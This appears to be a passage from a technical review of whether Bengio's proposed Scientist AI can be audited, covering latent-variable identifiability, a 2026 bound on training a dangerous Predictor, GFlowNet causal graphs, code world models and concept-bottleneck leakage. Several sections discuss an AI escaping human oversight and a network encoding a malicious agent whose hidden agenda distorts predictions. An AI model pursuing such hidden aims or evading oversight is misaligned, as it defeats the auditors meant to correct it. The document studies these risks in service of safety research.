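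In a talk in November 2025, Bengio argued that safety does not require a full solution to ELK. He treats the Predictor as a classifier that labels a statement true if its probability is close to 1, false if close to 0, and unknown otherwise. Training would use statements whose truth is certain, many of which can be deduced from other statements. At worst, he says, the AI would label some statements "unknown" when it could have deduced the answer, but a confident "true" or "false" could be trusted. He adds that this holds only in the limit, as data and computing power grow.

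Most questions about harm have no certain answer in advance, so Bengio proposes asking about the probability instead. Whether an action will cause harm may be uncertain, but the statement "the posterior probability that this action will cause harm is between 0.90 and 0.95" is either true or false, because the data and the prior determine that probability. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* adds a safety margin. If the Predictor's estimates are always within half a percentage point of the posterior, a guardrail that must block any action with more than a 1% probability of harm can safely approve actions whose estimate is below 0.5%. The paper leaves measuring the Predictor's error to future work.

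Bengio's argument suits a guardrail better than an audit. A guardrail can block an action whenever the Predictor is unsure, so knowledge missing from the Predictor's answers makes the system less useful but not more dangerous. If an auditor asks the Predictor whether another AI is deceiving its users and gets the answer "unknown", the auditor needs to know why. There may be little evidence, or the network may represent relevant information that its answers leave out. The 2026 paper acknowledges that a Predictor could have such hidden knowledge and still meet the paper's definition of epistemic caution.

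### Whether a variable means what its name says

A latent variable is identifiable if enough data would determine what it represents. Many are not, so a system could predict perfectly even when one of its variables represents something other than what its name suggests.

Suppose that in the blog post example, the probability that the author has a motive is 0.5 before the post appears, instead of 0.3. Let K be the statement "either the compound is toxic or the author has a motive, but not both". K also has a probability of 0.5 before the post and, like the motive, is independent of whether the compound is toxic. Anyone who knows whether K is true and whether the compound is toxic can work out whether the author has a motive. A theory that uses toxicity and K as the hidden causes of the post can therefore make exactly the same predictions about posts as one that uses toxicity and motive. It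 also needs the same number of probabilities, so it isn't longer in that respect.

If the network attached the name "the author has a motive" to K, the figures after the post would be as follows:

| What the variable named "motive" stands for | Its probability | Toxic if it is true | Toxic if it is false | Overall probability of toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author has a motive | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
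| K | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.41 |

Both rows pass the coherence check and give the same answer. But if the auditor learned that the author did have a motive and added this to the question, the mislabelled system would answer 0.23 instead of 0.31.

Locatello and colleagues proved a more general result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019). It covers models that explain data through several independent, continuous hidden factors. For any such model, there are infinitely many ways to blend the factors into new ones without changing the distribution of the data, and each new factor can depend on all the old ones. Identifying the real factors from the data therefore requires extra information, or assumptions about the model or the data.

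Researchers in causal representation learning, who try to recover causal variables from raw data such as images, have since found conditions under which this is possible. For example, if the data come from several environments, or from experiments that change one hidden variable at a time, a learner can, under further assumptions, recover the hidden variables, though not their order or units of measurement. Scientist AI would run no experiments during training, so it would have experimental data only if its dataset included records of experiments that others had run. The recovered variables also have no names, so even if a learner recovers the right one, someone still has to establish that "motive" is the right word for it.

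The direction of cause and effect can be equally hard to determine. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges that its framework cannot distinguish a model in which an object's mass in kilograms causes its mass in pounds from one in which the reverse holds. That case is harmless, but an auditor would care whether stress causes an illness or the illness causes stress. The resulting objection, that a system which never acts on the world can't learn what causes what, is too strong, because the dataset can include other people's experiments and the design rules out any cause dated later than its effect. But when neither experiments nor dates settle the direction, an arrow in a trace might point the wrong way without making any prediction worse.

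LawZero replies that a private meaning would take extra bits to describe and explain less of the data. The 2026 paper calls this argument semantic anchoring.

The paper does not treat this argument as proof, and it proposes tests for any system that is built. Researchers would check whether the system's answers stay the same when they paraphrase or translate a statement, and whether its probabilities are consistent when statements contradict or entail each other. They would compare its answers about whether a claim is true with its answers about whether someone made the claim. They would also test factual questions in fields where the training data consist mostly of claims, and inspect samples from the Explainer.

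Some of these tests would catch the confusion between K and motive, but others might not. Researchers could tell the system that the author is on a competitor's payroll and that laboratory tests have confirmed the compound is toxic. The probability of a motive should stay high, but it would fall towards zero if the variable stood for K, because K is false when both statements are true. A paraphrase test could miss the error, because the system would give "motive", "ulterior reason" and "conflict of interest" the same probability if all three had acquired the same wrong meaning. Tests of meaning are therefore most informative when they use facts that someone has checked independently.

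Laboratory measurements provide plenty of such facts about toxicity, but no instrument measures motives. Anchoring is therefore likely to be weakest for statements about intentions, which an auditor looking for hidden aims would need to rely on. To address this, the 2026 paper proposes that the system should express uncertainty when a statement's meaning is poorly anchored. That would protect the auditor only if the network's uncertainty increased when it misread a statement, which the paper presents as an assumption to test.

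When asked at the 2025 talk which part of the research programme might prove hardest, Bengio named this problem. He said he had arguments that the meaning of latent variables should not drift, but he could not completely rule it out. He suggested developing tests to check that the variables have the same meaning as in an ordinary language model. That standard is sensible for everyday words, since language models learn from how people use them, but it would be less useful for a concept that nobody had used before.

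### Theories without human concepts

A preference for short theories may lead to new concepts. Suppose that some combination of a molecule's size, charge and flexibility predicts toxicity well, and that chemists have no name for it. Defining the combination adds 200 bits to the theory, but each use saves five bits compared with using familiar terms. After 40 uses, the savings equal the length of the definition. After 1,000 uses, the theory is 4,800 bits shorter than one that uses only familiar terms, and its prior probability is 2⁴⁸⁰⁰ times as high.

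Human scientists introduce technical terms for much the same reason. "Entropy" and "gene" were once unfamiliar, and students now learn them. An auditor could perhaps learn a machine's concepts the same way, but this might take months for each field. A system that improved quickly could also replace its concepts faster than people learned them.

Bengio and colleagues expect limited computing power to push the system towards human-style explanations, as in their example of chemistry and quantum physics. But a chemist can keep only a few factors in mind at once, while a neural network can combine thousands in a single step, so the two may simplify in different ways.

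In the 2026 design, every variable has a sentence as its name, but that sentence can still describe an unfamiliar concept because it may include mathematics and computer code of any length. A latent statement could read "0.37 times the molecule's surface charge plus 0.12 times its flexibility exceeds 4.1". A chemist could calculate whether this is true without knowing why it matters.

Bengio argued in his talk that a text description gives each variable its meaning. He expects the system to handle descriptions it has never seen, as language models already do. This would let people ask questions in their own terms, but the network might still rely on other concepts to answer them. Designers could restrict the Explainer to familiar statements, but if an unfamiliar one would improve the prediction more, leaving it out would make the answer less accurate or the explanation less complete.

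Bengio does not expect readability to reduce predictive power. In April 2026 he told Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that Scientist AI might be more capable than current systems because its training would focus on what is true. Wiblin doubted this, saying that AI companies would probably invest more in the approach if it were so. Bengio replied that the companies did not really understand the work, partly because he had yet to publish the mathematics, and that competition kept them focused on small improvements to existing methods. The lack of investment is weak evidence either way, since companies can overlook good ideas. But Bengio's reply does not show that a system limited to readable statements would predict as well as an unrestricted one.

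Wiblin's introduction to the interview also mentions critics who think the approach would be less technically solid in practice than on paper and may arrive too late to matter. Delay would make the design less useful but not harder to audit. The doubts about technical soundness do matter for audits, because the replies about anchoring, caution and coherence all depend on training that comes close to its mathematical target.

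Another worry is that a theory could explain the data and score well while encoding an agent whose hidden agenda distorts some predictions. Bengio and colleagues think this is unlikely for two reasons. Describing the agenda would take extra bits, which would lower the theory's prior probability. Working out the agent's plans would also use computing power that the network needs for accurate predictions elsewhere. They add that the threat needs more research. Their first reason assumes that the theory would work just as well without the agenda. It would be weaker if describing an agent turned out to be the shortest way to explain some of the data.

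*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues that if a theory about a malicious agent became dominant, people could discover it by asking the Predictor to explain its data. The Predictor would also expect the agent to do harm, so the guardrail would block more actions. A harmful process could still exist in the network's weights without appearing in any theory or trace.

### The 2026 safety bound

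The 2026 paper addresses that possibility by arguing that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. This argument is meant to hold even if no one solves ELK or reads the network's internals.

The designers first choose a harm, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the odds of that harm by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answers. The paper then sorts all possible Predictors into bands according to their training error, so that those in one band are about equally far from the posterior overall. Its main theorem is

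P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase the dangerous fraction of a band. If at most one Predictor in a trillion is dangerous in every band, and training increases this fraction at most a thousandfold, the probability of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a billion. If training could increase the fraction a trillionfold, the bound would be 1, which is true of any probability.

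The proof is short. In each band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most C_bad times the fraction before training, which is itself at most R_shell. Averaging over the bands gives the result. How reassuring the bound is therefore depends entirely on how small C_bad and R_shell are.

According to the paper, R_shell should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In its example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users, or 10,000 in all, to cause them severe harm. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

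The paper presents this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the figure depends heavily on that assumption, which may not hold because a network uses the same weights for every message. If its weights led it to underestimate the danger of emotional dependence, it could misjudge most of the 10,000 messages for the same reason. The dangerous fraction might then be closer to one in a hundred than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper acknowledges a version of this problem in an appendix, where it says that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if harmful errors lie in directions in which the network can change a great deal with little effect on its training error.

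According to the paper, C_bad should be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers in the world. The training signal would not favour dangerous Predictors over harmless ones in the same band, so their share could increase only through an accidental correlation with something that training does respond to. This makes deliberate steering less likely, but it is less reassuring about a shared mistake like the one in the chatbot example, which training might favour because it makes the network's calculations easier.

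The bound also measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm. If the data gave no evidence of a hazard, a Predictor could contribute to that hazard without counting as dangerous. The paper leaves such cases out of scope, along with deliberate misuse and mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

The paper acknowledges that neither factor can be computed directly in practice. It suggests training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones in narrow bands of training error. Finding many in one band would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it. If researchers drew 1,000 Predictors at random from a band and found no dangerous ones, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of the Predictors in that band were dangerous. Drawing such a sample from the bands with low training error would also be hard, because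 networks with random weights almost never predict well. The paper suggests that sampling methods from statistical physics might help. Even with a suitable sample, researchers would have to recognise a dangerous Predictor when they tested one, including one that gave coherent explanations for its answers.

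## Experiments that learn explicit causal models and programs

Researchers have trained systems to learn world models from data in readable formats, some as causal graphs and some as computer programs. The causal graphs can now include more than a thousand variables, and the programs can simulate video games. These experiments mostly measured accuracy, so whether people can follow the models remains largely untested.

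### Building a causal graph one arrow at a time

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. It must be acyclic, meaning no path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. There are 29,281 such graphs for five variables and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for ten. A computer that scored a billion graphs a second would need more than 130 years to score all the ten-variable graphs. Methods that reuse partial results can avoid scoring each graph separately, but exhaustive search is still infeasible beyond 20 to 25 variables, according to *Causal Discovery on Higher-Order Interactions* (2025).

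Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, sampled graphs instead of listing them. Bengio was one of the authors. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a neural network that builds an object in steps, and training pushes it to produce each object with a probability proportional to a score. For a causal graph G and data D, the score is the prior times the likelihood,

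R(G) = P(G) × P(D | G),

so a perfectly trained network would sample graphs from the posterior. It builds each graph as follows:

1. It starts with all the variables and no arrows.
2. It gives a probability to stopping and to each arrow it could add. A simple check rules out arrows that are already there or would close a loop.
3. A random draw with these probabilities either adds an arrow or stops.
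4. The network repeats the second and third steps until it stops.

If the only variables are "it rained" and "the grass is wet", there are three possible acyclic graphs: one with no arrow, one with an arrow from rain to wet grass, and one with the reverse arrow. If their scores are 2, 4 and 4 (invented figures), the network should stop without adding an arrow with a probability of 0.2 and add each arrow with a probability of 0.4. After adding one arrow it has to stop, because the other would create a loop.

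Here anyone can find the right probabilities by dividing each score by the total of 10. The total becomes too expensive to compute as the number of variables grows, so training compares neighbouring graphs instead. If G′ is G with one more arrow, the network should satisfy

R(G′) × B × P(stop | G) = R(G) × P(add the arrow | G) × P(stop | G′),

where B is 1 divided by the number of arrows in G′. This factor is needed because the network can add the same arrows in different orders. A graph with three arrows can arise in six ways, and without the correction the network would produce such graphs too often.

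In the example, the left side is 4 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.8 and the right side is 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. If the network had given the arrow a probability of 0.7, the right side would be 1.4, and training would adjust the weights to reduce the difference between the two sides. Once the condition holds for every pair of neighbouring graphs, the network samples graphs in proportion to their scores.

The two graphs with an arrow have equal scores because observations of rain and wet grass can show that they occur together, but not which one causes the other. A good sampler should therefore return both. When Deleu and colleagues ran BCD Nets, a rival method, on protein measurements, it returned only two distinct graphs in 1,000 samples. The GFlowNet returned many, including graphs that differed only in arrows whose direction could not be determined from the data. An auditor with only the two BCD Nets graphs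 could easily have mistaken an arbitrary direction for a finding.

The GFlowNet is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and its weights are no easier to read than theirs. But people can read the graphs it produces. They can also check the network without reading its weights, because the ratio of the probabilities it assigns to any two graphs should equal the ratio of the graphs' scores.

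### How accurate the small graphs were

Deleu and colleagues tested the GFlowNet on 20 simulated datasets, each with five variables and 100 observations. With so few variables, they could score all 29,281 possible graphs and compute the exact posterior. The GFlowNet's probabilities for individual arrows and for longer causal paths correlated strongly with the exact ones.

They then simulated data from graphs with 20 variables and about 40 arrows, again with 100 observations per dataset. The GFlowNet did about as well as the established methods, including Markov chain Monte Carlo. With 50 variables it remained competitive, but its results varied more between datasets, and the authors suspected that the network had not fully learned the condition above.

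The GFlowNet did much worse on real data. The 2022 experiments used measurements of 11 proteins in 853 human immune cells, for which biologists had proposed a reference graph with 17 arrows. Deleu and colleagues measured how often a true arrow received a higher probability than an absent one. On this measure, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The GFlowNet scored 0.541, and the six other methods scored between 0.479 and 0.548. They also counted how many arrows one would have to add, remove or reverse to turn a sampled graph into the reference graph. The GFlowNet needed about 23 changes on average and the best method about 18, while a graph with no arrows would have needed only 17.

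Deleu and colleagues point out that the reference graph may be partly wrong. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026), which uses the same proteins, does not treat it as the true causal graph, because observations alone cannot determine one. Data from experiments on the cells helped. With 5,400 measurements, many from cells that biologists had treated with chemicals, the GFlowNet scored 0.700 and the exact posterior scored 0.816, so the network's approximation lost a good part of what the data could show.

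The 2022 method also needed a formula for the likelihood of the data under a graph, and such formulas exist only for simple kinds of causal rule. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues, 2023) removed this restriction with a GFlowNet that first builds the graph and then samples the numbers in each variable's rule. On five variables, the probabilities it gave to arrows were typically within about 2 percentage points of the exact ones, compared with about 22 points for the next best method. On 20 variables, it predicted new data better than every rival method when the rules were linear, and was competitive when they were nonlinear.

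The non-linear rules were small neural networks, with about 111 weights for each of the 20 variables. A reader could see which variables affected which, but not how. For example, she could see an arrow from rain to wet grass but not tell whether rain makes the grass wetter or drier. Bengio and colleagues regard a neural network inside a theory as a last resort, but the 2023 experiments used one for every rule in every non-linear test.

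The 2023 paper also applied the outside check, comparing the probabilities the network gave its sampled theories with the theories' scores. The two were closely correlated on simulated data. On 4,200 protein measurements they were still correlated, but the network underestimated the probability of the theories it sampled. The match improved when the researchers cut the data to 100 measurements. Deleu and colleagues had already found in 2022 that larger datasets made training harder, because more data concentrates the posterior on a few graphs, and adding a single arrow can then change the score enormously. Scientist AI would learn from far more data, so its network would face this difficulty more severely unless the newer training methods avoid it.

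The largest real dataset in the 2023 paper had 61 genes and 2,628 observations. On this dataset, the GFlowNet predicted unseen data better than two Markov chain methods did. No one knows the true graph for these genes, so better prediction does not show that the learned arrows are right.

### Larger graphs with less information in them

GFlowNet tests have not become much larger since then. *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* (2026) tested up to 15 variables, which allow about 2.4 × 10³⁵ graphs, and *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* ran tests with 10 simulated variables and with the 11 proteins. Other methods have handled far larger problems, but with simpler rules or less information about uncertainty.

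Han, Vo and Brown (2025), in *Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data*, estimated the probability of each causal arrow among 521 human genes. They used data from experiments in which biologists altered the activity of one gene at a time and measured the others. The method assumes that someone has intervened on every variable and that all effects are linear. Linearity makes the result easy to read because a single number describes how strongly one gene affects another, but Han, Vo and Brown acknowledge that real genes have non-linear effects.

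In simulations with 500 variables, the method took about 46 minutes on three high-end graphics processors, and its probabilities were conservative. Han and colleagues had no true graph for the real genes, so they tested whether the results were repeatable. Arrow probabilities from different parts of one experiment had a correlation of 0.85 on a logarithmic scale, and those from two independent experiments had a correlation of 0.57. These figures depended on a prior that favored graphs in which a few genes affect many others. With a prior that spread the arrows evenly, the first correlation fell to 0.69. An auditor would therefore need to examine the prior as well as the graph.

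There are 270,920 possible arrows among 521 genes. A list of their probabilities is easier to use than thousands of sampled graphs, but it leaves out which arrows occur together. Suppose half the plausible graphs explain a disease through gene A and the other half through gene B. The arrow from each gene would have a probability of 0.5, and the list would look the same if half the graphs used both genes and half used neither.

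In *CauScale*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on simulated datasets with known graphs to output arrow probabilities for a new dataset in one pass. It handled 1,000 variables in less than a second, but its accuracy depended on how closely the new data resembled the training data. With 100 variables, its average precision (100% when every true arrow ranks above every false one) was 99.6% on linear rules and 50.3% on polynomial rules, which were not in its training data. With 1,000 variables and polynomial rules, all its graphs contained loops and needed nearly 4,000 corrections on average, although the true graphs had only about 2,000 arrows.

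In *Mapping and Advancing the Scalability–Accuracy Frontier of Nonlinear Causal Discovery* (October 2026), Suhr, Xu and Vreeken compared four families of methods and found that CauScale and similar networks were fast but much less accurate than a direct search for the best graph. They sped up the search by computing the statistics it needs once and reusing them, which let it handle 1,600 variables in minutes. In their models, each variable is a sum of smooth curves, one for each direct cause, plus noise. This may be the most readable form of non-linear rule in any of these experiments, because a person can plot each curve separately. But it cannot represent combined effects, such as two drugs that are harmful only when taken together. The search returns a single graph, with no probabilities for the alternatives.

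| Work | Largest test | What a person can read | How it expresses uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleu and colleagues, 2022 | 50 simulated variables | Arrows | A sample of whole graphs |
| Deleu and colleagues, 2023 | 61 genes | Arrows, with neural networks as the rules | A sample of whole theories |
| Han and colleagues, 2025 | 521 genes | Arrows, each with one effect size | A probability for each arrow |
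| Peng and colleagues, 2026 | 1,000 simulated variables | Arrows | A probability for each arrow |
| Suhr and colleagues, 2026 | 1,600 simulated variables | Arrows, with a curve for each cause | None |

The 2025 Scientist AI design would need the kind of uncertainty shown in the table's first two rows, but at a larger scale than in the last row. All five papers evaluated graphs by comparing them with a reference graph, with other runs or with new data. None of the results show whether a biologist could find a wrong arrow by reading the 521-gene graph.

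### World models written as code

A program can describe more than a graph can, because it can include conditions, loops and objects that come and go. Here is an invented fragment of a world model for a game, written in the programming language Python:

```
def next_state(state, action):
    if action == "open door" and "key" in state.inventory:
        state.door = "open"
    return state
```

Even someone who has never programmed could probably work out that the door opens only for a player who has the key.

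WorldCoder (Tang and colleagues, 2024) learns programs like this by acting in an environment. A language model writes a program that predicts the result and reward of each action. The system tries actions, and the language model revises the program based on what happens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the language model builds a simulation of the world instead of simulating the world itself. After that, the system only has to run the code to make a prediction.

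Code has an advantage over the explanation traces of Scientist AI because the program alone produces the prediction, so reading it gives a faithful and complete account. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such systems, makes a similar point when it separates the language model, which writes the code, from the world model, which runs. The language model's weights can affect a prediction only through the text of the program. In a trace, by contrast, a neural network supplies every probability.

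WorldCoder searches for one large program that describes everything in its world. This needs less data than training a neural network, but according to *PoE-World* (2025) it struggles with anything more complex than simple grid worlds, where characters move between squares. PoE-World uses many small programs, each covering one regularity, and multiplies their predictions. Suppose a program about gravity gives a probability of 0.9 to the player falling and 0.1 to the player staying put, while a program about ladders gives 0.2 and 0.8. The products are 0.18 and 0.08, and dividing the first by their sum gives a 69% probability of falling.

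The system learned models of complex Atari games from a brief demonstration. One game was *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores a maze of rooms full of keys, ladders and traps. The models were accurate enough for a planner to use them to choose actions. This result gives some support to the expectation that a good world model will consist of many small mechanisms. The drawback is that a reader can judge the ladder program alone but has to combine it with every other relevant program to know what the model predicts.

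Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave a language model records of play and the rules of a board or card game in ordinary language, and had it write a program that implements the game. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists the functions in such a program, which return the legal actions, the state after an action, the player whose turn it is, the rewards, and what each player can see. For games with hidden cards, another function samples a complete game history consistent with what a player has seen. This is a small-scale version of what Scientist AI would do when it samples values for latent statements.

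A standard search program then used the code to choose moves, and played better than the language model did when choosing moves directly. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduced this result on tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. But as with Go, a person can't tell from the rules why the search chose one move over another.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* also tested the usual check on these programs, which compares their predictions with what happens in randomly played games. A program can pass and still be too inaccurate to play well, because a rule that rarely comes up in random play may decide a serious game.

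Reading a program might reveal errors that random testing misses. A chess player who looked through a program for the castling rule would notice if it was missing, even if castling rarely came up in random games. But only someone who already knew the rule would think to look for it, as with the corroded valve in the chemical plant.

Claims that people can read code world models rest mainly on the fact that the models are code. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) predicts that the approach will lead to "fast, interpretable and sample efficient" agents, and Lehrach and colleagues list verifiability among its advantages. These expectations are reasonable for short programs, but the evidence presented with them is about prediction and play, and a badly written program with meaningless variable names could do both equally well.

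The programs may also owe some of their readability to the language model's training on human text. A model that has read about keys and ladders will call a variable "key" and use the word as people do. This supports LawZero's hope that names in ordinary language will keep their meanings. But the same training makes the experiments easier, since a language model may remember the rules of a well-known game instead of inferring them. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* guards against this by using a game whose piece movements the language model could not recall when tested. On a subject nobody has written about, the model would have no rules to remember, but it would also have no familiar names to use.

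### Turning trained networks into programs

Another approach is to train an ordinary neural network and then convert it into something readable. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) combines mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what calculations a network's weights perform, with program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) applies program synthesis to attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its input. LawZero doesn't expect Scientist AI's inference network to be readable, but such methods could make it readable if they worked on large networks.

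A converted program is a faithful account of the network only if the two behave alike. If the network adds two whole numbers between 0 and 255, a computer can compare the program with the network on all 65,536 possible inputs. A network that reads 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs, so researchers could compare only a sample. If the program matched the network on 99.9% of the sample, it would still not explain the network's remaining answers, which matter most to an auditor looking for hidden aims. Researchers could avoid this problem by using the program instead of the network, if the program were accurate enough for the job.

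Researchers can also extract a causal graph from a trained network without converting all of it. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) trained transformers to predict the future values of several quantities that change over time. They then measured how much each prediction changed when they slightly altered each past value. The pattern of strong responses recovered the causal graph behind the data, and on difficult cases it did so better than methods designed to find such graphs. This suggests that a predictor can learn causal structure without being explicitly trained to. The extracted graph shows which past values matter, but not how the network's weights turn them into a prediction.

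### Learned world models without readable parts

Many of the learned world models that robots and game-playing agents use have no readable form. Dreamer, a family of systems by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, compresses each image from a game or camera into a list of numbers and learns to predict how those numbers will change after each action. It then practises in the situations it predicts. A person can have the system turn the predicted numbers back into pictures to see what it predicts, but the pictures do not show why it predicts that. In the joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPA) that Yann LeCun has proposed, a network uses the visible part of an image or video to predict a numerical representation of a missing part. An observer cannot simply look at this prediction, because it consists of numbers rather than a picture.

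*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts the "opaque latent states" of models that learn directly from pixels with the symbolic simulations that programs provide. It also notes that code has a drawback, because agents have to write, revise and run their simulators repeatedly. Learning from pixels remains attractive because nobody has to decide in advance which objects or variables the world contains.

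Some systems combine code with neural networks. In *Code World Model* (2026), a language model that writes code tracks what exists and happens in a simulated world, and a neural network turns that record into realistic video. A person could learn from the code that a bridge has collapsed, but not why the network drew the rubble as it did. Scientist AI would divide the work similarly, but its neural network would determine the answers.

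### From closed worlds to open-ended knowledge

In the causal graph experiments, people chose and named the variables before learning began. A column labelled with a protein's name already has a meaning, so the method only had to find the causal arrows between variables. Scientist AI would also have to propose latent variables, which the 2022 GFlowNet did not do. *FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) partly addresses this with a network that predicts where unmeasured common causes affect the data. On 14 real and partly simulated datasets, the network recovered causal graphs better on average than 18 other methods. Learning that two symptoms share an unmeasured cause is useful to a doctor, but someone still has to find out what that cause is.

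Because people wrote the games' rules, a short and exact program for each game exists, and a learner can test its own program by trying an action and checking the result against the prediction. A system that learns only from records cannot run such tests on how a conflict of interest affects what a scientist publishes, which follows no written rules. For much of medicine, law and politics, there may be no program that is both short and accurate.

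The size of a world model may be less of an obstacle to an audit than the difficulty of judging each causal link. Suppose a model had 100,000 variables with two direct causes each, for a total of 200,000 links. At one minute per link, one person could look at them all in about 420 working days, and a team of 20 could finish in a month. A minute would be enough to judge the link from rain to wet grass, but not most links between genes, which biologists can spend years investigating.

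The 2026 design avoids writing out a model of this size. A trace for one question might contain five to twenty statements, and at that size GFlowNets came close to the exact posterior or were competitive with other methods. But those experiments had measurements for every variable, while a trace about a blog post would include the author's motive, which nobody has measured.

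## Experiments with networks that must reason through named concepts

The causal graph experiments began with measurements that people had already named. A concept bottleneck model instead begins with raw data, such as an x-ray. It uses the data to estimate a set of variables that people chose and named in advance, then computes its answer from those variables alone. Experiments with these models therefore help test whether naming the variables is enough to make a network auditable. The estimates are often accurate, and correcting a wrong one often improves the answer. But the variables can also carry information that their names do not cover, which researchers call leakage.

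### Correcting a concept

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks to grade the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays. Each network had two parts. The first estimated ten features from the x-ray that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. The second computed the grade from those ten values alone. If the network reported a bone spur where a radiologist saw only a flaw in the image, she could change that value and get a new grade.

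The data consisted of 36,369 x-rays with radiologists' ratings of the features and the grade. Koh and colleagues also built networks that identified 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs using 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour. They trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, the answering part learned from the true concept values. In sequential training, it learned from the values that the already trained concept part produced. In joint training, both parts learned at once, with a combined penalty for wrong concepts and wrong answers.

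| Network | Typical error in the arthritis grade (scale of 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential network needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard one. On birds, the bottleneck reduced accuracy, though the joint network recovered most of the loss. The networks also predicted the concepts accurately, getting about 3% of bird attributes wrong.

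The bottleneck also made the bird networks less dependent on the background. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misidentified 63% of the birds, while the joint bottleneck network misidentified 48%.

To measure the effect of corrections, the researchers replaced the network's estimates with the recorded values. Correcting two of the ten x-ray features cut the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. With birds, results improved greatly only when they corrected several groups of attributes. No radiologist or birdwatcher took part, so these figures show what a checker who never made a mistake could achieve.

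Corrections helped most in the independently trained networks. In a jointly trained x-ray network whose training put little weight on the concepts, replacing the estimates with the true values made its grades slightly less accurate. That shouldn't happen if each variable represents the concept it is named after.

### How a named variable carries something else

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), explain the problem with cats and dogs. Suppose a network has to tell them apart using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Every animal in the photographs has both, so the true values are always yes and yes, and the answering part should do no better than guess. But the concept part passes on probabilities, and joint training could lead it to produce these (the figures are invented):

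| Photograph | Fur | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Dog | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The answering part can now output "cat" whenever the first number is larger, and it will always be right. An auditor who looked at the concepts would correctly see an animal that almost certainly has fur and a tail, but the network's output was "cat" because the first number was larger, not because of the fur and tail.

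Joint training rewards this code. With the logarithmic penalty used for language models, lowering one probability from 0.98 to 0.96 adds about 0.02 to the penalty, while knowing the species instead of guessing reduces it by 0.69. Giving the concepts more weight in training might only lead the network to use a smaller difference. Lowering the probability to 0.979 adds only 0.001 to the unweighted penalty, and 0.979 is still different from 0.98.

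Because of this code, a true correction can also make the answer wrong. If someone confirms that the dog has fur by setting that value to 1, the first number becomes the larger one, and the answer changes to "cat".

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage by training x-ray networks with a single concept each. Predicting the grade from a radiologist's true rating of one feature gave a typical error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the feature. The joint networks had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, so each was passing far more information through its single variable than the rating of that feature. The independent and sequential networks did about as well as predictions from the true ratings, or only slightly better, which suggested that training the two parts separately would prevent leakage.

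A model's estimates of named concepts can also carry other information about the input. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues trained a network to estimate whether a handwritten digit was a four and whether it was a five, using images that included no fours or fives. They then trained a separate network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two probabilities. The correct answer to both questions was always no, so if the probabilities had carried only information about the two concepts, the second network's accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

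Here nothing in the concept part's training rewarded it for encoding whether a number was odd or even. The information still leaked, because each probability reflects how much an image resembles the concept. An image of a nine, for example, may get a slightly higher probability of being a four than an image of a zero does, and the answering network can learn to use such differences. Mahinpei and colleagues found the same effect with meaningless, randomly generated concepts.

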